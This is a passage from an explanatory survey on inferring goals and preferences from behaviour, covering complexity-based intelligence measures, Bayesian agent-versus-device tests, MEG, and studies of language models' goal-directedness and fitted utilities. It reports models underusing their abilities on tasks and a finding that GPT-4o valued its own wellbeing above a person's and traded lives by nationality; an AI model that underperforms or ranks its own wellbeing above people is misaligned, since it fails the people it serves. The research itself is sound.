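In words, anyone who wants to do as well as the agent has to spend at least g bits more than it takes to specify what she believes and wants. The terms are:

- π′ is any rival policy that does at least as well as π. The agent's own policy is one of these, so g can't exceed C(π).
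- E[U | ζ, π] is the expected utility of π according to the agent's beliefs ζ. She loses no marks if those beliefs are false.
- C(U) is the cost of the utility function, including the cost of computing it.
- ζ₀ is a default set of beliefs, which gives each environment a weight of 2⁻ᶜ, where C is the environment's cost.
- D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the default. It is the average of log₂(ζ₀/ζ) over environments drawn from ζ₀. If she gives every environment at least 1/1,024 of its default weight, the divergence is at most 10 bits. If she entirely rules out something that the default allows, it is infinite.

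The definition gives a policy a number g for each utility function U. To attribute a utility function to the policy, we look for the U that maximizes g.

### Four utility functions for one player

An average chess player wins half her games at the local club. She habitually guards her queen and never gives it up, even as bait or in exchange for her opponent's. Suppose that 1,023/1,024 of her belief is about the rules of chess and the people at the club, and the remaining 1/1,024 is the default. Her beliefs then count for at most 10 bits. Suppose also that her policy counts for 10,000 bits, each doubling of running time adds 50 bits, and memory adds none. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

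| Utility function | C(U) | Cheapest policy that does as well as hers | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 500 | 6,000 | 5,490 |
| Lose | 510 | 100 | −420 |
| Copy this player's moves | 10,020 | 10,000 | −30 |
| Win without giving up the queen | 540 | 7,000 | 6,450 |

A rival needs a fairly good chess program to win as often as she does, and such a program takes 6,000 bits. Subtracting 500 bits for the utility function and 10 bits for the beliefs leaves 5,490 bits.

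A rival can lose as often as she does by resigning on the first move. That takes 100 bits, fewer than it takes to specify what losing is. Adding a minus sign to the utility function therefore lowers g by 5,910, even though it makes the function only 10 bits longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's symmetry between a reward function and its negative disappears, because it also requires a minus sign in the planner, and this definition has no planner to negate. The definition assumes that agents tend to succeed at what they want, so a player who hated winning and reliably acted against her own wishes would be classified as one who likes to win. Most people would accept that assumption, but the player's moves are not evidence for it.

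The utility function built to fit her moves scores close to 0. Only her own policy matches all her moves, so the shortest policy that does as well takes 10,000 bits to describe. But the utility function has to contain those same moves, so its description is slightly longer.

The last row has the highest score. The player refuses to give up her queen and so fails to win some games she could have won, which means her results understate her skill. A program without this handicap can match her results with 6,000 bits, but one that has to keep its queen must play better in other ways, which takes 7,000. Adding the queen to the utility function takes 40 bits and increases the number of bits needed to match her by 1,000.

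The definition therefore treats her habit as a preference. She may really have that preference, or she may guard her queen only because a teacher once told her that whoever loses the queen loses the game, and would stop if someone showed her the games she had lost by guarding it. Her moves would be the same in both cases. In the second case, a helper that maximised the attributed utility function would keep guarding her queen even when this lost her a game she wanted to win.

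The definition works better for other failings. If she sometimes blunders in time trouble, with no pattern to her mistakes, a utility function that favoured them would have to list them one by one, and the added complexity would outweigh the gain. Noise can therefore count as error under the definition, but a bias tends to count as a preference when it is easy to state and makes success harder.

### Ways to cheat

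One commenter doubted that any reward function could be much simpler than the policy it explains, because a reward function built to fit a policy is just the policy plus a little extra code. Any way of shortening the function would also shorten the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the function. Kosoy agreed that this is true of reward functions built this way, and said that the definition rules them out for that reason. Other reward functions can be much simpler than the policies that pursue them, such as the one for winning in the table.

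Kosoy also says that nobody can cheat by hiding the policy in the beliefs, but the formula as written seems to allow it. Suppose a player takes her moves from a table of 10,000 random bits. We attribute to her a simple wish to thrive, and we put 1,023/1,024 of her belief on a world in which she thrives until she first departs from the table and then never again. The remaining 1/1,024 stays on the default, so the penalty for these beliefs is at most 10 bits, however long the table is. To do as well by these beliefs, a rival has to follow the table, at least until discounting makes the rest negligible, and so needs nearly 10,000 bits. The random player would then count as more intelligent than the chess player. If we replaced the random moves with the chess player's own, the same trick would also beat every row of the chess table.

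This works because the divergence penalizes an agent for neglecting possibilities that have substantial weight under the default, but not for the detail of what she believes instead. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, fixes this in a later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which subtracts the joint description length of the utility function and the program that specifies the beliefs. Beliefs that contain the random table now lower the score by about the table's description length. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies usually score low on this measure, even though most of them have long descriptions. Changing the language shifts the score by at most a constant, which avoids the problem with Legg and Hutter's measure, although the constant may be large.

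ADAM counts only description length. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a commenter objected that this would give some highly agentic programs low scores, because powerful optimisers can have short descriptions. For example, if the rules of chess take 500 bits and an instruction to search every line of play to the end takes 150, a 650-bit program can play perfectly. No player could then score more than 650 − 500 − 10 = 140 for wanting to win. Kosoy replied that ADAM was a toy model for this reason, and that a realistic version would also count computation.

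The size of the penalty for running time also matters. Chess has something like 10⁴⁵ possible positions, which is about 2¹⁵⁰. If each doubling of running time adds 1 bit, a program that works through every position has a penalty of only about 150 bits, for a total of 800. No player can then score above 290 for wanting to win. With 40 more bits, the same program can play perfectly for the utility function that protects the queen, so the limit there is also 290. With a penalty this small, the two explanations of our player may tie. At 50 bits per doubling, the penalty for the search is 7,500 bits on top of the program's other 650, and the values in the table become possible.

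Kosoy treats the prices of computation as a description of the agent's circumstances, and expects an agent that is very smart when those prices are low to remain so when they are high. This is reasonable for a measure of intelligence but more awkward for attributing preferences, since a person's fondness for her queen shouldn't depend on the prices we set.

### Whether highly intelligent agents have nearly unique goals

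Kosoy hoped that these ambiguities would fade as agents become more intelligent, and put this forward as a conjecture that opposes Armstrong's thesis. Suppose a policy has intelligence of at least g relative to one pair of utility function and beliefs, (U, ζ), and also relative to a second pair. Let π₁ be the best policy for the first pair and π₂ the best for the second. For any small number ε, the conjecture says that there is a g high enough to guarantee

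E[U | ζ, π₂] ≥ E[U | ζ, π₁] − ε.

A helper that adopts the wrong explanation of a sufficiently intelligent agent would then lose almost nothing by the standards of the right one.

Someone objected that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so this wouldn't let us infer U. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves U, not necessarily to infer it. If the agent's policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. Kosoy hoped to extend the result to an agent that does the best it can with limited computation, so that a helper with more computation could do better for it. Kosoy added that the conjecture as formally stated was probably false, though some other version might hold.

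The idea behind the conjecture is still plausible. A nearly perfect chess player who wants only to win will give up her queen whenever that wins, so she will do visibly badly at the goal of winning while keeping her queen. A middling player can do fairly well at both goals. The conjecture doesn't cover agents whose intelligence falls below the threshold, which presumably includes most of the people whose preferences we would like to know.

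*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the question and assumes the agent's beliefs are known. The candidates are then the utility functions that come closest to giving the highest score. Kosoy expects a stable answer for highly agentic policies but not for every system, since nobody has a canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. The revised conjecture is roughly that, in the extreme case where a policy is the ideal one (AIXI) for two computable utility functions, the two functions must agree near every possible history, apart from scale and zero point.

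This version is false too. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked about a program that plays Go and a strange position it never reaches. Changing the utility of that position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect how the program plays. Kosoy accepted the point and gave a cleaner example, in which the second utility function is 0 after some action the agent never takes. Another commenter constructed two utility functions that differ along the path the agent follows, although repeating one action forever is best under both.

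Such differences don't matter to the agent, but they may matter to a more powerful helper. If the helper can reach positions the agent never could, it will have to act on the values it has attributed to those positions, which the agent's behaviour has never tested. As in the locked club door example, a change of environment separates two reward functions that had fitted equally well.

If we don't know the agent's beliefs either, then even an ideal agent's preferences are ambiguous, as they were with Ana and Ben, who took their umbrellas for opposite reasons. Kosoy acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we can change beliefs and utilities together without changing the decision problem, and suggests trying to recover only their product.

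### Finding agents in a physical world

All these measures start from a policy, so somebody has already decided what counts as the agent and what counts as its actions. But a physical world contains only arrangements of matter. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) asks how to attribute utility functions to any piece of such a world. He uses cellular automata, which are collections of cells that change state by a fixed rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. A structure is a pattern on a finite set of cells at one time step.

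Oesterheld treats a utility function u as a hypothesis about why the structure s is there. He imagines that somebody chose s in order to maximise u, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal u would pick s. If many structures serve the goal equally well, each is less likely to be chosen, so s provides less evidence for that goal. For example, entropy increases almost everywhere, so an increase around some object is no reason to think the object wants it.

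Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible structures, about a million, and that the chooser picks at random among those that achieve the goal. For one invented structure, and with only four candidate goals, the calculation might go as follows:

| Goal | Bits to describe it | Structures that achieve it | P(u)P(s \| u) | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the neighbouring cells empty | 18 | 2⁶ | 2⁻²⁴ | 79% |
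| None (constant utility) | 6 | 2²⁰ | 2⁻²⁶ | 20% |
| Have exactly this structure exist | 30 | 1 | 2⁻³⁰ | 1% |
| Increase entropy | 12 | 2¹⁹ | 2⁻³¹ | Under 1% |

The made-to-order goal explains the structure perfectly but is too specific to have much prior probability. Meaningless structures, including the rock, should end up with most of their probability on the constant function, so Oesterheld doesn't need a separate test for what counts as an agent. He treats the utility functions as competing hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1, but mentions an alternative in which a structure may have several utility functions or none, as a patient may have several diseases or none.

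Oesterheld wanted to state preference utilitarianism without first assuming a list of agents. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He defines the welfare of a structure s in a history h as Σ P(u | s) u(h), the average of all utility functions weighted by their probabilities given s, and then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. He doesn't claim that a structure has a real utility function, since only the structure exists.

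Keeping all the hypotheses instead of choosing the best one helps little when the differences in complexity are large. If we gave each utility function in the chess table a weight of 2ᵍ, winning without giving up the queen would get 2⁹⁶⁰ times the weight of simply winning, so the weighted average would be almost identical to the queen-guarding function.

Oesterheld lists several other limits. Nobody can compute the formula, even for a simulated cellular automaton. The probability P(s | u) requires an account of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute. The utility functions u and 2u represent the same preferences but count differently in the sum, and he leaves open how to compare different individuals' welfare. He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check because the formula is incomputable.

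### From measuring agents to helping them

Kosoy also moved from policies to physical worlds, using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents who can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses, as she explained in AXRP's episode 14 (2022). Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, extend it to agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Their hypotheses describe both the physical world and which computations it runs, and an agent is one of those computations. They define its intelligence as

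g = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as the agent].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, g is 10 bits. This definition is close to the 2014 formula, with a logarithm added. It is also close to the definition with π′, provided that the random policies are mostly simple. When a policy's probability halves with each additional bit of complexity, the chance of drawing one that does as well as the agent depends mainly on the simplest such policy.

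The physicalist theory oddly required that an agent's losses never increase when the universe runs more computations, which made the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine things worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know how the theory could model humans as agents, and listed some possibilities. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

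Kosoy used these tools in PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal for safe AI. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which agents exist and which of them are its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. It discards hypotheses that contain suspicious precursors, such as beings who might be running it in a simulation to manipulate it, and acts on the combined utility functions of the human precursors. Kosoy suspected that an imperfect agent's utility function would be somewhat ambiguous, but thought one could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk. For our chess player, an arbitrary choice would decide whether the AI may ever sacrifice her queen.

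The proposal later became physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed computational superimitation. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. The AI recognises its user by the tight loop of cause and effect between them when it starts up, for instance because she reads its output while it watches her through a camera. It counts only her past self as the user, so it has no incentive to change what she wants. The AI's hypotheses describe her as a program with an output for every input, so they specify what she would do even in situations that never arise.

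Kosoy also has a new reply to Armstrong's objection that humans have no utility function. She argues that when we ask whether an AI is good or safe, we already treat ourselves as having fairly well-defined values, so modelling humans as having a utility function suits the question even if the model is only approximate. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison would be convincing if reasonable ways of attributing values to a person gave nearly the same answer, as reasonable ways of drawing the sun's edge do. But the two best explanations of the chess player give different answers in any game that the player can save only by giving up her queen.

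Kosoy herself raises another difficulty with superimitation. The AI can presumably infer a utility function more or less perfectly only in the limit of unlimited intelligence, where the agent's policy is already optimal and the agent needs no help. For any less capable agent, errors in the inferred utility function may cancel what the AI gains by pursuing it better than the agent does. Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage that doesn't come from the inference, such as a much faster computer. With a large enough advantage, even a helper that wrongly insists on guarding the queen would win far more games for the middling player than she wins now.

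## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a simpler description

"It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone's motion, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. Kosoy's complexity-based measure should give a stone a low score for every utility function. A more direct test is to compare explanations that mention a goal with explanations that don't, and see which predict the behaviour better.

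### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this test into a calculation. The observer records what a system senses and does, and draws up two lists of hypotheses. Each hypothesis on the first list describes a device, which is a rule that goes straight from what the system has sensed and done to its next action. Each hypothesis on the second describes an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. Every hypothesis gives some probability to the actions the system actually took. Let M_d be the weighted average of these probabilities over the devices, and M_g the average over the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

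P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a chess program reaches six positions in which it can either recapture a piece or make one other sensible move. The observer considers two goals and three devices, weighting the two goals equally and the three devices equally. Under every hypothesis except the coin-tosser, the program makes the move that the hypothesis favours nine times in ten. In the first case below, recapturing is the better move in three positions, and the program recaptures in exactly those three. In the second, recapturing is better in all six, and the program recaptures every time.

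| Hypothesis | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to win | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Wants to lose | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| **Average for agents** | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Always recaptures | 0.0007 | 0.531 |
| Never recaptures | 0.0007 | 0.000001 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| **Average for devices** | 0.0057 | 0.182 |
| **Probability of an agent** | 98% | 59% |

The program plays equally well in both cases, but in the second a simple reflex explains its moves just as well as a wish to win. Similarly, a thermostat's rule, "start heating when it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature", so neither description has much of an advantage. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues point out that the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is purely reactive, yet is very naturally described in terms of goals. Described as a device,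 it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

The result depends on what the observer puts on the lists. If he adds three device rules that don't fit the behaviour at all, the average for devices halves, and the probability that the second case involves an agent rises from 59 to 74 per cent.

One could try to avoid such choices by counting every possible program as a device and halving its weight for each extra bit of length. But some of these programs work out the best action for some goal and take it. The length of the planning code therefore limits how far an agent description can outperform a device description, however much behaviour the observer sees. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem but introduces the opposite one. The penalty applies to planning by devices but not to planning by agents, so everything may start to look like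 an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function, but the behaviour doesn't determine that choice either.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Both kinds of hypothesis allowed for mistakes at an unknown rate. The likelihoods they report imply these odds:

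| What the triangle does | Favoured description | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

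The method finds stronger evidence of a goal for the triangle that took a detour than for the one that went straight to its balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple reflex is unlikely to end up there, and this outweighs the evidence against a goal from the wasted steps.

The calculation by Orseau and colleagues doesn't test whether the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, because avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals. They note that one might be tempted to describe it that way. For the random triangle, the odds favour a device over an agent by 12 to 1, but both explain its behaviour less well than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better explanation, was 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, and would have been 138.6 for guessing.

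In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device explanation is favoured by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows for an occasional change of goal, the agent explanation is favoured by about 700 trillion to one. The second assumption seems better because people do change their minds, but it comes from the observer's knowledge of people and not from the triangle's path.

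### Doing better than a random guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the random guess as a baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a noisy maximiser of U predicts an agent's actions better than a uniform guess does. For a known utility function U and a policy π, it is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

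The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The model policy π_β is a Boltzmann policy in which β sets how strongly the agent favours actions that are better for U. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly, and as β grows it approaches always taking the best action. Among all policies with the same expected utility, π_β is the most random, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond its expected utility.

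Their simplest example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is log 2, at which the model also assigns probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. If the mouse's actions couldn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would score 0.

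The only kind of failing the model allows is noise. The chess player in the earlier match kept her knight in both games, which was a mistake in one of them. If U is her chance of winning, the best β is about 1.6, and she scores 0.04 out of a possible 1.39. If U also includes a fondness for knights, with each one worth 0.3 of a win, keeping the knight is best both times and she scores the full 1.39. So MEG, like Kosoy's measure, tends to treat a consistent bias as a preference.

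### Seeking and avoiding get the same score

MEG gives U and its negative the same score, because the search over β includes negative values, for which the model makes worse actions more likely. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore also scores 0.19 for the utility function that rewards getting the cheese, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any non-zero number leaves the score unchanged.

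They defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance on U is an accident. A player who loses every game to weak opponents is clearly choosing moves based on whether they lead to a win or a loss. But we can't tell from her MEG whether to help her win or lose.

They also describe a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse on U than a random policy would. The mouse that avoids cheese then gets −0.19 for wanting it and 0.19 for wanting to avoid it. The fix matches common sense, but like Kosoy's measure, it assumes agents tend to succeed at what they want.

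### When the utility function is unknown

An observer who doesn't know which utility function to test can choose a set of them and take the highest MEG that any member achieves. MacDermott and colleagues represent the set with a neural network and adjust the network step by step to improve its predictions. This search can miss the highest value, so its result is only a lower bound.

The observer also has to decide what the utility functions may depend on. If they may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can construct a function, as Shah does, that rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore usually let utility depend only on states of the environment. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful, since that text is its actions.

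Even with sensible variables, MEG can't always distinguish an agent's final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the MEG score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as the score for next week's. An observer can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour without waiting a week, but may not learn what the agent ultimately wants.

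Two experiments tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent tries to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff by the wind. One made the policy more random. The other kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Policy | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
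| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Randomness lowers both scores, as it should. Except for a small rise at four squares, enlarging the goal lowers the score for the true reward, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. For the one-square goal, the search found nothing that scored as well as the true reward, which illustrates that its results are lower bounds.

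The score for the true reward is surprisingly low when only 10 per cent of the agent's moves are random. One likely reason is that the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while this agent is as likely to stray towards the cliff as anywhere else. An agent with the right goal can get a low score because its mistakes don't follow the pattern built into the model.

The most awkward result for attributing preferences is that the best-scoring utility function need not be the true one. When an agent is rewarded for reaching any of four squares, the optimal policy always heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behaviour better than the true reward does, because fewer policies do well on it. But an observer who adopted it would wrongly expect the agent to ignore the other squares if the nearest ones were blocked.

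### Language models that don't use their abilities

MEG also can't distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that tries and fails. A teacher who suspected a chess student wasn't trying could give her puzzles from games she had lost. If the student solved them easily, lack of skill wouldn't explain the losses.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to AI systems that work through text. They split a task into parts, measure how well a model does each part on its own, and simulate how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is

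GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model with poor abilities can therefore score 1 if it performs as well as those abilities allow. A negative score means it performs worse than chance, so this measure does distinguish pursuing the given goal from working against it.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from up to five simulated blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model's towers would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as accurately as it usually measures a single block, and that its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its GD is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

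Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Two GPT-4 models could build specified towers almost perfectly, but lost this advantage when they also had to plan which towers to build.

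The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what it was capable of. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether long conversations were hurting the models' performance. When they took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task, so length wasn't the main reason for the shortfall.

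The method assumes that a model can put the parts together and that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. The conversation logs mostly support the first assumption, although on some tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model with a low score may still have goals. Companies may train models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model pursuing those aims would measure each block once. The study measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions and doesn't identify what it pursues instead. All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

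*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also considers that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It tests an agent's abilities, then changes the environment without making the task harder or easier. The agent coped with these changes and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

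### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

Everitt and colleagues gave models a goal and measured how well they pursued it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked what models prefer when nobody gives them a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

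They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted other answers from the same model, more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, like the chess player's among openings, occurred in under 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for a system that chose between each pair at random. When Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

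*Utility Engineering* compared different goods by fitting curves of the form U(N) = a log N + b, where N is a quantity such as a number of lives saved. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Critics doubted that such answers reveal values. Some models strongly favour an option because of its position, whether first or second. GPT-4o mini, for example, could reverse its choice between saving a life and receiving some money when the two options changed places. Averaging over both orders makes these models look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues reply that indifferent people also have to pick something. This is reasonable for a person, but a model that always answers "A" is better described as following that rule than as valuing every option equally.

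The question can also be interpreted in different ways. People recover from illnesses every day, so news that one person was saved adds little to what the model already expects, while an unexpected gift of $30 is a real change. A model that compares the two as news may choose the money without valuing it more than a life. Mazeika also said in an online discussion that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, which suggests that the most alarming figures result from models answering without reasoning first.

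The finding that one ranking fits the answers has held up better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and countries. The fitted utilities predicted answers not used in the fitting with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average, and never below 88.9 per cent. But a good fit doesn't establish that a model has a goal. A system that always chose the more pleasantly worded option would also have a consistent ranking, without being disposed to bring about any of the outcomes. The paper also tested whether the rankings influence what models do, and reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

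*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that psychologists are also familiar with such gaps between stated preferences and behaviour. One response is to give choices consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences, and when choosing among questions, they favoured those that involved explaining concepts or troubleshooting. This shows that the models were not just stating preferences without acting on them, but a tendency to pick familiar kinds of work could produce the same choices as a liking for it.

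Another response is to measure beliefs separately. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks models what they believe, estimates their utilities from their decisions, and separates the resulting losses due to false beliefs from those due to the wrong preferences. It finds that models fall short of maximising expected utility but still treats the framework as useful. The accuracy of this separation depends on how accurately the models report their beliefs.

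Consistency may also be limited to rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The estimates did not meet this condition, and no single utility function could represent them accurately. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so these findings don't contradict the earlier results, but they are a reason to distrust exact exchange rates.

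### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

In all these tests, the observer makes choices, such as which rules to list or which variables a utility function may depend on. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid such choices. They start from a standard definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each of these conditions requires a choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

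A stick in a person's hand may count as part of her or part of her surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in his model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having 20° as its goal, unless the observer has a rule for excluding such goals. A fixed policy is adaptive if the agent only has to respond differently to different inputs, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same input.

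Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size for blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Suppose that someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

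Orseau and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they describe their probabilities as subjective. But a verdict that depends on a starting point needn't be arbitrary, because evidence can overwhelm the initial odds. An observer who began a million to one in favour of the circling triangle being an agent would still end up over 200 to 1 against. Evidence can't add a hypothesis that the observer left off his lists, though, as in the case of the triangle that changed its goal.

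The thermostat case also seems less troubling because the two verdicts are about different systems, and both lead to correct predictions. The thermostat on its own will keep switching the altered heater on when the room is cold, and its designers, if told about the change, would build another thermostat. Once the observer has chosen which system to ask about, the answer doesn't depend on him.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't defined reference frames mathematically. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one reference frame to another, but nobody has supplied such rules for agency. Without them, it is hard to say how often reasonable frames would give different answers. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett. This would rule out saying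 that a rock wants to block pipes, because anyone who believed that would expect the rock to adapt, and it doesn't. But we couldn't use it to decide whether the chess player overrates her knights or is fond of them, because both descriptions predict every move she makes.

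## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of the agent's mistakes

To choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour, researchers often assume that a person makes particular kinds of mistakes, then work out which preferences would lead someone with those mistakes to act as she did. The inferred preferences always depend partly on the assumed mistakes, because behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique split between a planner (how she chooses actions) and a reward (what she wants).

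### What noisy choices can measure

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as noise:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

As before, Q(a) is the value of action a, and a higher β means more reliable choices. For any two actions a and b, the rule gives

log(P(a)/P(b)) = β(Q(a) − Q(b)).

Suppose a player always opens with either the Sicilian or the French, and picks the Sicilian in 73 per cent of her games. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1. She may value the Sicilian 1 unit more than the French and have a β of 1, or value it 10 units more and have a β of 0.1.

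If β stays constant, an analyst can still compare the strengths of one person's preferences. If she picks the French over the Caro-Kann 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in utility is about 2, so this difference is twice the first, whatever β is. The analyst can't compare different people this way, because a clubmate who picks the Sicilian 95 per cent of the time may care more about it or may just be more consistent.

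The rule also makes serious mistakes rare. With two options and a β of 1, the agent picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time if it is worse by 1 unit, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it is worse by 5. The rule therefore suits someone whose attention lapses now and then, but not someone who makes the same serious mistake every day.

### A mistake that repeats

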